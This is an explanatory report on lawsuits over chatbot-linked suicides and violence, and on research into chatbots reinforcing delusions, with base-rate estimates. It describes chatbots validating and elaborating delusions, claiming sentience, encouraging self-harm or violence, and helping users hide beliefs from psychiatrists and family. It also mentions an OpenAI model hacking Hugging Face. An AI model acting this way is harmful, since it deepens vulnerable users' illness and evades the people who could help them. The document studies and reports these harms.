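A POLITICO writer, quoted in teaching slides from George Mason University (2026), was premature in calling the opinion AI's "Big Tobacco Moment". Much of the force of the tobacco litigation came from internal company documents that became public through the courts, and Garcia's case ended before anything similar could happen.

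In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle several families' suits. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that Conway's court dismissed the case before it and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case for good cause. Fortune (2026) described the settlement as "in principle", with no published terms and no admission of liability. Character Technologies praised its own steps on teenage safety in a joint statement with the Social Media Victims Law Center, which had represented the families. The law firm's signature is weak evidence that the product had become safe, because a firm that has just settled a case has reasons to be gracious.

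The settlement also ended the case before a jury could decide whether Google was responsible. Character.AI's two founders had worked at Google before starting the company and later returned there, and Google had invested heavily in it. A Google spokesman told ABA Journal that Google had "never had a role in designing or managing" Character.AI's model, which Garcia's lawyers disputed.

### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

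Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself under court supervision. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) reports that investors had valued the company at more than a billion dollars in March 2023, when it had no revenue. When it filed, it had more than $50 million in debt and planned an auction starting with a $20 million bid from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

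Character.AI mainly blamed its bankruptcy on the cost of developing its product. In a court application quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it also attributed its cash shortage to "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The filing establishes that the litigation was expensive and frightening to investors, but little else. It doesn't show that the company was at fault, because lawsuits can drain a company's money whether or not it is.

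The bankruptcy affects anyone who still has a claim. A Chapter 11 filing automatically pauses most private lawsuits against the company, and the plaintiffs become creditors who wait with the others to be paid. Unless bidders go well above $20 million, many creditors will probably recover only part of what they are owed. States suing to enforce consumer laws, as Kentucky is, can usually continue, but they cannot simply collect any money they win. A buyer may also acquire company records that families who have not yet sued may need, possibly including old conversations.

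### Raine and the other San Francisco cases

*Raine v. OpenAI*, over the death of Adam Raine, is now part of a group of cases before one San Francisco judge. Plaintiffs had filed suits against OpenAI in several California counties, and in early 2026 a judge considered a petition to coordinate them. Matthew Raine and First County Bank, which acts for the estate of Suzanne Adams, opposed the petition, but the California Superior Court (2026) granted it and paused the cases until a trial judge took charge. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported thirteen suits.

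Each family in the coordinated San Francisco cases keeps its own lawsuit, with its own facts about what happened and why. In a class action, by contrast, one plaintiff represents many people and the court decides their claims together. One judge handles questions that arise in all the San Francisco cases, such as which internal documents OpenAI must hand over and whether ChatGPT is legally a product. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* describes their common subject as the allegation that GPT-4o was defective.

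Judge Ethan Schulman now runs the proceeding. In August 2026 he appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs and warned them to work together without "undue disagreement or delay", according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The proceeding had grown to 33 suits by December. The court does not appear to have set a trial date. On 1 December KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) still described the families as learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible at all.

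OpenAI has argued in this proceeding that ChatGPT is a service, Focal News reported. Strict product liability lets an injured person win by proving that a product was defective, without proving that its maker was careless, but a family suing over a service would normally have to prove negligence. If Schulman agreed with OpenAI, the families would lose one of their best legal routes, though he would not have decided whether ChatGPT contributed to anyone's death.

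Discovery could reveal more than such a ruling. Matthew Raine claims that OpenAI rushed the safety testing of GPT-4o, and only the company's documents and staff can confirm or refute this. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) describes the coordination of the cases as a change from isolated complaints to large-scale product litigation. One judge oversees discovery, so families who could not afford a long fight over documents on their own can share the results. However, courts often let companies keep commercial records confidential, so the public may see these documents long after the lawyers do, if ever.

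Suits outside the group concern other deaths and injuries. One in federal court concerns the murder of Suzanne Adams and the suicide of her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause it because a similar case was already pending in state court. Seeborg refused in April 2026 because the state case might not settle every claim, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He decided only that the two cases could run at once, though Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* makes the ruling sound like a defeat on the substance.

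### When the company is accused of failing to warn

Two sets of suits concern shootings and raise the question of what OpenAI must do when a user seems dangerous to others. A woman sued over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

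OpenAI will find it harder to claim that it could not have known in the other set of lawsuits, which concerns a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Victims and their families allege that OpenAI's safety team recommended referring the attacker's account to the authorities, and that officials in charge of public relations, including its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, overrode the team. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI disputes this account. If the company's internal messages support the families, the case will be evidence about how OpenAI weighs safety against its reputation, whatever a court decides about its legal duty. Adam Raine's flagged messages raise the same question.

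### The state suits

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed a suit in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states' central charge is that OpenAI deceived the public, and parents in particular, by saying ChatGPT was safe when it was harmful.

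The states give examples of ChatGPT assisting with suicide and violence, offering dangerous medical advice and encouraging delusions. They also say OpenAI put up a façade of safety, citing, among other things, its charitable origins, a pledge to devote more computing power to safety research that they say it did not keep, and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app. They argue that warnings from whistleblowers should have alerted the company. A secondary claim is that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent.

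Unlike the families, a state suing over deceptive marketing does not usually have to prove that the product killed a particular person, so the hardest question in *Raine* may barely arise. The states would have to show that OpenAI's statements about safety were misleading, which makes their cases the closest any court has come to judging the claim of a good safety record. Even so, a court would examine particular statements to consumers. Judges tend to excuse vague boasts, known as puffery, and a company's praise for its own track record might well count as one.

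Eight of the nine state suits were filed in October. They share lawyers and contain long identical passages, as Bernard and Hendrix point out, so they are better understood as one set of allegations that eight attorneys general have endorsed than as separate investigations that reached the same conclusion. The suits also cover matters far from private conversations, including the summer's hacking of Hugging Face by an OpenAI model, and Idaho's suit refers to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". A finding against OpenAI could therefore rest on facts that have nothing to do with suicide.

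OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. The company introduced a version for teenagers in August, and Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the states' allegations may predate that version. The states answer that the current version is not clearly less dangerous. A company spokesman, Drew Pusateri, also said OpenAI was committed to working with states on "pragmatic AI policies", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying its hurting kids* (2026).

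The litigation could end in a settlement, as the states' claims against Meta did. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram. The agreement stopped a trial over social media addiction and settled claims by nearly every state. A similar settlement with OpenAI might protect more children than a verdict years later, but it might also mean that no court rules on what ChatGPT did to its users.

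### What settlements leave open

Clay Calvert writes on free-speech law for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. In *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, Calvert (2026) discusses what the Character.AI settlements would leave unresolved. One issue is whether chatbots are products or services. Another is causation, which courts must decide case by case because many things influence a suicide. Calvert thinks the ultimate question may be whether the First Amendment protects what chatbots write, and he has argued that it does. If it does, most of the families' claims, including those for negligence, would fail unless they could meet the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement to violence.

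A court could accept his argument and rule for OpenAI in *Raine* even if ChatGPT helped to bring about Adam's death, just as the law can protect a book that persuades a reader to do something terrible. An award of damages would not necessarily mean that a jury had found ChatGPT's design defective, because the jury might have decided only that OpenAI gave parents no adequate warning.

A radio host sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT produced false information about him, and he lost partly because the company had warned users that its answers could be wrong, ABA Journal reported. That reasoning may help companies accused of giving bad information. It is less useful against a family that says a chatbot encouraged their son to keep his despair secret, since a warning about accuracy would not lead anyone to expect that.

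The lack of a verdict against a chatbot company is poor evidence that chatbots are safe. The first widely known suit was filed only in October 2024, and the defendants settled it. If companies settle the cases they most fear losing, the cases that reach a jury will be weaker than average, and a run of company victories would make their record look better than it is. But a settlement does not show that the company was at fault. A company may pay to avoid legal fees, bad publicity or the risk of a jury trial, and a grieving family may accept because it cannot face years of argument about its child.

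Settlement also reduces what the public can learn. Garcia's complaint remains available, with the messages her lawyers chose, but Character.AI no longer has to disclose the surrounding conversations, its internal warnings or its engineers' explanations in that case. Because the terms are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the families accepted limits on what they may publish. A settlement in *Raine* could keep the transcripts sealed permanently, whereas a trial would probably unseal many of them and let doctors and researchers read the passages each side cites in context.

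## Whether chatbots create or deepen delusions

Researchers have read chat logs handed over by some users who developed delusions and by relatives of others. Psychologists have also tested how chatbots respond to a delusional user, and how flattery from a chatbot affects people with no mental illness. The results bear on two claims that people often confuse. One is that a chatbot can deepen a delusion that someone already has or is starting to form. The other, for which there is much less evidence, is that it can create a delusion in someone who would otherwise have stayed well.

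### How a conversation could feed a delusion

Most reported cases begin with ordinary requests and drift towards personal or philosophical subjects, until the user voices an unusual belief. Such beliefs are fairly common in the general population. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) explains that a clinically serious delusion differs from them mainly in how much the person thinks about it, how firmly they hold it and how much distress it causes. A chatbot could therefore do serious harm by increasing any of these, even if it did not suggest the belief.

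*"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between validation, where a chatbot accepts a delusional belief as true, and elaboration, where it adds delusional content that the user did not provide. If a user writes that a flickering street lamp is sending a message, a validating reply agrees that the message is real, and an elaborating one says who sent it. Nicholls and colleagues suggest that validation may be most dangerous for people already prone to delusions. Elaboration could, in theory, draw in people without the usual risk factors, because the chatbot supplies much of the belief. They did not test this on users.

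A model might accept a false premise because of sycophancy, but also because models learn from fiction as well as fact. Talk of secret codes and hidden watchers resembles the opening of a thriller, so a model is likely to continue it as one. In the tests by Nicholls and colleagues, xAI's model Grok sometimes wrote in its visible reasoning that the user seemed to be role-playing, but it never checked whether this was true. Mehta and colleagues found real conversations that seemed to begin as role-play or fiction and gradually turned into sincere belief.

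A chatbot writes fluently and confidently whether or not it has reliable information. If it also claims to have feelings, a user may take its agreement with a delusion as the word of a trusted friend. Relatives and doctors who doubt the belief can then seem less credible than the chatbot. The user may come back more convinced and state the belief more firmly, which completes the loop that Au Yeung and colleagues call bidirectional belief amplification.

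The earlier parts of a conversation also shape a chatbot's later replies, which researchers call in-context learning. The original ChatGPT could take in only about 3,000 words, so it lost the start of a conversation after a handful of exchanges. Some recent models can take in more than a million tokens (words or pieces of words). Nicholls and colleagues argue that AI-associated delusions could not have taken their present form without this increase.

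*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) divides the development of a delusion into four phases, with the belief hardening between the seventh and ninth turns of a conversation. Real cases often run to hundreds or thousands of exchanges, so the order of the phases is more useful than their timing.

### Where a chatbot could break the loop

A chatbot could interrupt this process at several points. When a user first voices a strange belief, it could ask whether they are writing fiction. If they are not, it could respond to their fear and offer another explanation, much as clinicians take a patient's distress seriously without confirming the belief behind it. Mehta and colleagues note that flat contradiction often fails with delusions, so simply telling the user they are wrong might achieve little.

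To challenge a delusion late in a long conversation, a chatbot would also have to contradict its own earlier endorsements of it. The second chatbot that Allan Brooks consulted had an easier task, because it had played no part in building up his delusion.

Companies that check replies one at a time may miss the danger. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) points out that each reply can appear benign while the conversation as a whole shows a user losing touch with reality. One remedy is to track the user's state. In *AI Psychosis* (2026), researchers scored the user's messages for delusion-related language and adjusted the chatbot's replies to the current score, which substantially weakened the escalation. But a company that did this would be keeping an automated record of its users' apparent mental health. Mehta and colleagues warn that such labels could stigmatise people or lead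 to unjustified restrictions on their accounts, and that religious or joking statements are especially easy to misclassify.

### One conversation, five models

Nicholls and colleagues gave five models the same delusional conversation history to test whether it changed their behaviour. The history came from September 2025, when a researcher used the ordinary ChatGPT interface to talk to GPT-5 as Lee, an invented user with depression and little social contact. Over 116 turns, Lee came to believe that reality was a computer simulation that he could edit. The chatbot took the name Anima and claimed that it was becoming conscious.

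The team then sent each model a series of worrying messages, such as a plan to stop psychiatric medication or to withdraw from the family. They sent twelve of the messages three times, once with no history, once after the first 50 turns and once after all 116. They sent four more only with the full history. Raters with training in psychology scored each reply from 0 to 3 on risky behaviours, such as validation, and on protective ones, such as suggesting outside help. The raters did not know which model had written each reply.

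GPT-4o's average risk score was 0.77 with no history, 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after all 116. Google's Gemini 3 Pro went from 0.90 to 2.08. Grok 4.1 Fast already scored 1.65 with no history, so it had less room to get worse. The other two models, GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.5, became more protective. After 50 turns, their protective scores had risen from 1.71 to 2.71 and from 1.96 to 2.79, respectively. For these two models, the earlier messages seem to have served as evidence that Lee was unwell.

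GPT-4o supported Lee in hiding his simulation beliefs from a psychiatrist. Gemini urged him to stay on his medication, saying this would protect his ability to record glitches in the simulation. Nicholls and colleagues call this "harm reduction within the frame". It is fragile, because a user who decides that Gemini has misunderstood the simulation no longer has a reason to be careful. Claude typically stopped the exchange, denied being Anima or conscious, admitted its part in building up the belief and directed Lee to other people. But in one reply, it told Lee that the awakening might be real before arguing against recruiting followers.

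Nicholls and colleagues used one staged history and usually collected one reply per test, although they repeated two tests five times and got largely consistent answers. Lee was fictional, so nobody can tell whether Claude's approach would have helped a real user or GPT-4o's would have made one worse. Two of the five models still resisted the delusions after a long delusional history, so such a history does not always lead a model to reinforce them.

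Real conversations may be harder to handle. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm, and newer models wrote the next reply. GPT-5.4, a later relative of GPT-5.2, gave more delusional replies and tried to discourage violence less often when the conversation history was longer. In another comparison, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% with 350 earlier messages added.

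This conflicts with the finding that conversation history makes the safer models safer, possibly because Lee's story moved steadily towards unmistakable symptoms, while real users may give less obvious signs. Replaying a conversation also leaves out the actual product's memory features and standing instructions, so Moore and colleagues think their test may underestimate how often some deployed chatbots behave this way.

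### What the real conversations contain

The replayed conversations came from a collection that Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. The collection contains 391,562 messages from 19 people in 4,761 conversations, most of them with GPT-4o. Some of the 19 volunteered through a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that AI has harmed them emotionally.

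The researchers wrote 28 labels for things a user or chatbot might express and had a language model apply them to every message. They checked a sample of 560 messages by hand and found that the model matched the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time, so the percentages below are approximate.

About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. In 21.2% of their messages, the chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient, and in 37.5% they attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. Every user treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and in all but one of the logs the chatbot claimed emotions or otherwise presented itself as sentient.

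Some of these exchanges closely fit the loop. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. But a person who is already infatuated will write more love messages and more messages of every kind, so romance may result from heavy use as well as cause it.

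The chatbots sometimes endorsed dangerous thoughts. The researchers confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of those cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. After 82 messages about violence towards others, it discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged the violent thoughts in 33.3%.

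Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, so they had no comparison group. If chatbots praise heavy users who stay well just as much and declare love to them just as often, these behaviours alone cannot explain why the 19 became ill. The logs do show that the chatbots endorsed users' beliefs, added to them and made claims about themselves that users then built on.

### Who influences whom

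Even if all of this is true, the chatbots may only have echoed people who would have become just as deluded without them. Mehta and colleagues tested this with essentially the same collection of logs. They labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, then compared a statistical model in which user and chatbot influence each other with one in which the chatbot does not influence the user.

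Both models predict whether the next message will endorse a delusion. For a user's message, the two-way model works like this:

log-odds of a delusional message = the user's baseline + influence of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages + influence of the user's own earlier delusional messages

Adding 1 on the log-odds scale multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Each delusional message has an effect that shrinks by a fixed proportion with every turn. If a new delusional message arrives before the last one's effect has faded, the effects add up. A matching equation predicts the chatbot's messages.

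The two-way model fitted the logs much better. The standard test statistic was 2,988, and chance alone would rarely produce a value above 8. But with about 390,000 messages, even a small effect would be statistically significant, so the estimated effect sizes are more informative.

| Influence of delusional messages | Initial strength (log-odds) | Turns until half has faded | Average strength during the conversations (log-odds) |
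|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on the user's own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A delusional message from the user strongly affected the chatbot, but the effect was almost gone within a few turns. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first and lasted longer, although half of it faded in less than one turn. This effect kept building up again because the chatbots produced delusional messages so often. The software labelled 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion, compared with 15.3% of the users' messages.

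The chatbot's influence on itself was the strongest overall. With an average strength of 1.09, its earlier statements roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion. In these logs, chatbots' tendency to keep endorsing delusions once they had started was a bigger problem than sycophancy, which public discussion has mostly blamed. Making a model less eager to please might not stop that tendency. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after a harmful reply, as well as whether it avoids writing one.

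This evidence rests on the order of events, which makes it weaker than an experiment. For example, a user may be sliding into mania over an evening. Their early messages contain hints of delusion that the labeling software misses, the chatbot responds in kind, and then the user states the belief outright. The chatbot's delusional message comes before the user's and predicts it, but the illness caused both. The labels also don't measure how firmly people believed what they typed. Randomly assigning people to a chatbot that encourages delusions would settle the question, but it would be unethical.

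*DelusionEval* and the analyses by Moore and Mehta all draw on this one small group of users, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent studies would be.

### What flattery does to people who are well

Researchers can ethically test a milder form of the same process, as Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) did in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in Science. They first found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human advice-givers did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of the Reddit posts they were given in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

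Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then measured the effect. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model in an eight-turn live chat.

After the live chat, people who had talked with the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point (25%) more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where participants' sense of being right rose by 62% in one experiment and 43% in the other. Participants trusted the sycophantic model more and were keener to use it again. It made no significant difference whether they believed the reply came from a person or an AI, or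 whether the tone was warm or neutral.

The researchers assigned people at random, so the sycophantic replies must have caused the difference. This is the best evidence for the step in which a user comes back more convinced, and the participants were not selected for mental illness.

However, this outcome was far from a delusion. Someone who overestimates how well they behaved in a quarrel can still change their mind, and nobody has shown that weeks of agreement from a chatbot turn ordinary conviction into a fixed false belief. Open flattery was also not the main danger in the tests by Nicholls and colleagues, where praise scored low across all five models. Several of the most harmful replies contained no praise and simply took the delusion for granted.

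### Reports from users, families and doctors

The largest collection of accounts comes from psychiatrists at King's College London. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 185 usable reports from August 2025 to early February 2026 that people had sent to the Human Line Project. People wrote 95 of the reports about themselves, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the other 90. Two raters with clinical experience read each report.

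Of the 185 accounts, 102 contained descriptions consistent with delusions. Of those, 58 involved grandiose beliefs, 35 persecutory beliefs and 47 a belief that the AI was conscious. Fifty of the 102 described the chatbot validating the belief. The online form for relatives and friends did not ask whether the chatbot had agreed, so the other 52 are not evidence that it disagreed.

Over half of the 185 reports described social isolation, a third described a relationship breakdown and about a sixth described the loss of a job. Four described a death by suicide. The accounts are anonymous, so these four may include deaths that are already public, and adding them to a total could count some deaths twice.

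Morrin and colleagues call their findings "preliminary signal detection" and draw no conclusion about how common these harms are. The form was for people who wanted to report harm, so it attracted almost nobody who had used a chatbot heavily without trouble, and nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported. The researchers also do not conclude that chatbots caused the harms, because people were describing past events that they already blamed on a chatbot, and no diagnosis could be confirmed. Two of the team have research funding from OpenAI for unrelated work, and another runs the Human Line Project.

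Medical records avoid some of these problems because doctors write them to treat patients, not to support a complaint. In a study released in November 2025, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard and two colleagues searched the notes of a large psychiatric service. According to Moore and colleagues, the search found 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed. Au Yeung and colleagues cite the study as early evidence that chatbots may also have worsened eating disorders and other existing conditions. These people were already psychiatric patients, so the study is mainly evidence about whether chatbots worsen an existing illness. The count also probably misses cases, since doctors who don't ask about chatbots may not learn that a patient uses one.

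### Did the illness come first?

Sceptics have three main arguments. The first is that the illness came before the chatbot, which only gave the delusions a subject. Mehta and colleagues describe this rival explanation, in which the delusions might have unfolded in much the same way whatever the chatbot wrote.

A second argument against the idea that chatbots create delusions is that delusions have long drawn on the technology of the day. Psychiatrists wrote in 1919 about patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was acting on them through invisible wires. Later patients believed that radios were listening to them or satellites were spying on them. The psychologists Per Carlbring and Gerhard Andersson called their 2025 commentary *AI psychosis is not a new threat*. On this view, a patient who would have received messages from the television in 1960 now receives them from ChatGPT,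 and cases about AI have risen because the subject of delusions has changed.

Third, heavy use may be a symptom of mental illness, as Joseph Simpson expects the companies to argue. People who are becoming manic often sleep little and write a lot, and people who are becoming psychotic often withdraw from others. A chatbot that replies at any hour would attract both groups.

The second argument is the weakest, because a television does not answer its viewer. Hamilton Morrin, who led the study of the 185 reports, made this point to Scientific American in *Truth, Romance and the Divine*. Au Yeung and colleagues compare the cases to a digital *folie à deux*, an old psychiatric term for a delusion that two closely connected people share. The history of technology shows that people can develop such delusions without a chatbot, but a chatbot that agrees with them and adds detail could still make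 a difference.

The usual reply to the first and third arguments is that many of the people affected had no earlier mental illness. Morrin and colleagues' raters suspected a first episode in 44.9% of the reports and a worsening of an existing illness in 11.4%. In 2025, the San Francisco psychiatrist Joseph Pierre and colleagues published a case they called "new-onset" in the title.

The 44.9% is uncertain, though. The raters often disagreed about this item, with an agreement score of 0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Reports from relatives and friends also indicated a first episode about 27 percentage points more often than people's accounts of themselves did. The form for relatives and friends didn't ask about earlier diagnoses, and relatives and friends may not have known of any. Among people who reported on themselves, 54.7% mentioned a psychiatric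 diagnosis and 8.4% a psychotic disorder.

A well-documented first psychotic episode during chatbot use weakens the claim that chatbots affect only people with a known illness, but it does not show that the chatbot created the illness. Everyone who develops a psychotic disorder has a first episode, often after months of subtle changes that are recognized only in hindsight, so the person might have become ill anyway.

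Even if mania made a user write to ChatGPT all night, the replies could still have made the episode longer or more dangerous, just as alcohol can harm someone who started drinking because they were depressed.

### Is this a new condition?

Østergaard asked in a 2023 editorial whether chatbots might generate delusions in people prone to psychosis, and *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* traces the idea of "AI psychosis" back to it. By March 2026, Morrin, Luke Nicholls and colleagues had reviewed the subject in The Lancet Psychiatry. Their title uses "artificial intelligence-associated delusions" rather than "psychosis", and "delusion co-creation" for the process. The wording reflects a dispute about whether doctors are seeing a new condition or a familiar one in a new setting.

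Au Yeung and colleagues set out the case for recognising a distinct condition. A name would prompt doctors to ask about chatbots, and agreed criteria would let researchers count and compare cases. They cite the precedent of gaming disorder, which drew more attention after diagnostic manuals included it. They also point to differences from typical psychosis. Patients with schizophrenia may feel that an outside force controls them against their will and may lose interest in company, whereas some chatbot users willingly let the chatbot make their decisions and redirect their social life towards it.

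One argument against the label "AI psychosis" is that existing diagnoses may be enough. A doctor can diagnose an acute and transient psychotic disorder, or a relapse of an earlier illness, and record chatbot use as something that triggered or prolonged it. The label also presumes a cause, may stigmatise patients, and may lump together mania, emotional dependence and delusions, which need different treatment. People who have heard of the condition, perhaps from a chatbot, may start to interpret their own experience in terms of it.

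The arguments for caution about a new diagnosis are stronger at present. The features that look distinctive have been described largely in press reports and individual case studies, which favour unusual cases. Most of the benefits do not require a new diagnosis. Au Yeung and colleagues propose a "technological history", in which doctors ask which chatbots a patient uses, how often, at what hours and whether the patient thinks the chatbot is conscious. Clinicians could ask these questions now, as they already ask about alcohol and drugs, and regulators could log suspected cases without first deciding what to call them.

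### What kind of contribution

Psychiatrists distinguish between what makes a person vulnerable to an illness, what sets off an episode and what keeps it going. The evidence that chatbots contribute is strongest for the last of these. The logs contain thousands of replies that endorsed delusions, the statistical analysis suggests that such replies affected what users wrote next, and the experiments in Science showed that agreement from a chatbot makes people more certain. Each piece of evidence has different gaps, and the simplest explanation that fits them all is that some chatbots made some users' delusions firmer or longer-lasting. That is probably true of GPT-4o, the model in most of the logs.

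Whether a chatbot can set off an episode is less certain. It could do so by endorsing an idea the person would otherwise have dropped or, indirectly, by taking up time they would have spent sleeping or seeing friends. A few published cases fit this, but sleeplessness and isolation are also early signs of illness. To tell whether chatbot use caused them, researchers would need to follow heavy users from before any symptoms appeared.

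There is very little evidence that a chatbot can produce a delusion in someone with no vulnerability. The claim may be impossible to test, because doctors often recognise a vulnerability only after the person has become ill.

A chatbot can contribute to a death without having created the delusion behind it. Stein-Erik Soelberg may well have suspected his mother before he discussed her with ChatGPT. If ChatGPT's agreement turned a suspicion he might have doubted into a certainty he acted on, it contributed to her death, even though he was already ill.

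## How many cases chance alone would produce

To judge whether chatbots make suicide and delusions more common, we need to estimate the base rate among their users. Sam Altman has done a rough calculation for suicide, and Andy Masley has done one for delusions.

### Altman's sum on suicide

In September 2025 Altman told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that about 15,000 people take their own lives each week worldwide. He reasoned that if a tenth of them used ChatGPT, about 1,500 people a week might have talked to it and then killed themselves anyway. "We probably didn't save their lives," he said, according to Fortune.

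The World Health Organization's figure of about 720,000 suicides a year comes to nearly 13,850 a week, slightly fewer than Altman's. But ChatGPT has grown since he spoke. Its 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026 were about 14.5% of the world's 8.3 billion people, which gives:

13,850 suicides a week × 14.5% ≈ 2,000 suicides a week among ChatGPT users

That is more than 100,000 a year. The calculation assumes that ChatGPT users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else, which is unlikely to be exactly true. Young children rarely use ChatGPT and very rarely die by suicide. If we leave out everyone under 15, about a quarter of the world's population, users make up about 19% of the rest and the estimate rises to nearly 2,700 a week. But suicide rates in most countries are highest among old people, who use chatbots less, so a fuller adjustment for age would lower it again.

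Suicide rates also vary several-fold between countries, and OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China. The number could be higher if people who use chatbots are more likely to be mentally ill. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,847 people and found at least moderate depressive symptoms in 32.0% of those who used AI daily and 25.9% of those who did not. The true number could plausibly be half or double the estimate of 2,000.

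The sum also doesn't show how many of these people talked to ChatGPT about suicide, because it includes those who used it only for other things, such as fixing a spreadsheet.

### How a real effect could stay hidden

Both versions of the sum assume that ChatGPT makes no difference to anyone's risk, so neither can be evidence that it makes no difference.

If ChatGPT raised its users' risk of suicide by 1%, there would be about 20 more deaths a week, or about 1,000 a year. A weekly count that averages 2,000 varies by about 45 through chance alone (the square root of 2,000), so 20 extra deaths would not stand out in any one week. Over a whole year the extra deaths would exceed the random variation, but detecting them would require a precise expected number. The estimates above differ by hundreds of deaths a week, and death certificates do not record chatbot use.

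National statistics would not help, because they combine users with everyone else. Another 1,000 deaths would raise the world total by about 0.14%. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) note in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* that the US suicide rate rose by 37% between 2000 and 2018, before ChatGPT existed. That is an average of nearly 2% a year, far more than the change we would be looking for.

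A benefit of the same size would be just as hard to detect. If ChatGPT lowered the risk by 1%, about 20 people a week would survive who would otherwise have died, and most of them would never come to public attention.

If ChatGPT doubled its users' risk of suicide, it would add about 100,000 suicides a year, roughly 14% of the world total, and the increase would probably show up within a year or two in countries with good records. National statistics could therefore rule out an effect that large, but not a small one that still killed many people.

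Chance also explains only part of what the families describe. It can explain why a suicidal teenager had a ChatGPT account, and even why he told it about his plans, but not what ChatGPT wrote back, such as its request that Adam Raine not leave a sign for his family to find.

### Masley's sum on delusions

In the June 2025 essay described earlier, Masley made a similar calculation based on what he called "very rough guesses". About 24 million people have schizophrenia and 40 million have bipolar disorder. He cited a study that found religious delusions in 25–39% of patients with schizophrenia and 15–22% of those with mania or bipolar disorder, which gives 12 to 18 million people. Taking the higher total, he estimated that 1 person in 444 is highly prone to religious delusions. At that rate, a billion weekly chatbot users would include 2.25 million such people.

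He then assumed that 10,000 users had come to believe a chatbot was God. That is 1 user in 100,000, and about 1 in 225 of the users he considered already prone to such beliefs. He concluded that the reports were unsurprising.

The 10,000 comes from the phrase "tens of thousands" in the headline of a paywalled article. A larger number would not undermine his argument, since even 50,000 believers would be a small fraction of 2.25 million. The main weakness is that he compares people who could develop a delusion with people who did. Similarly, a large city has far more people with peanut allergies than ever collapse at one restaurant, but we can't infer from that whether the restaurant put peanuts in the sauce.

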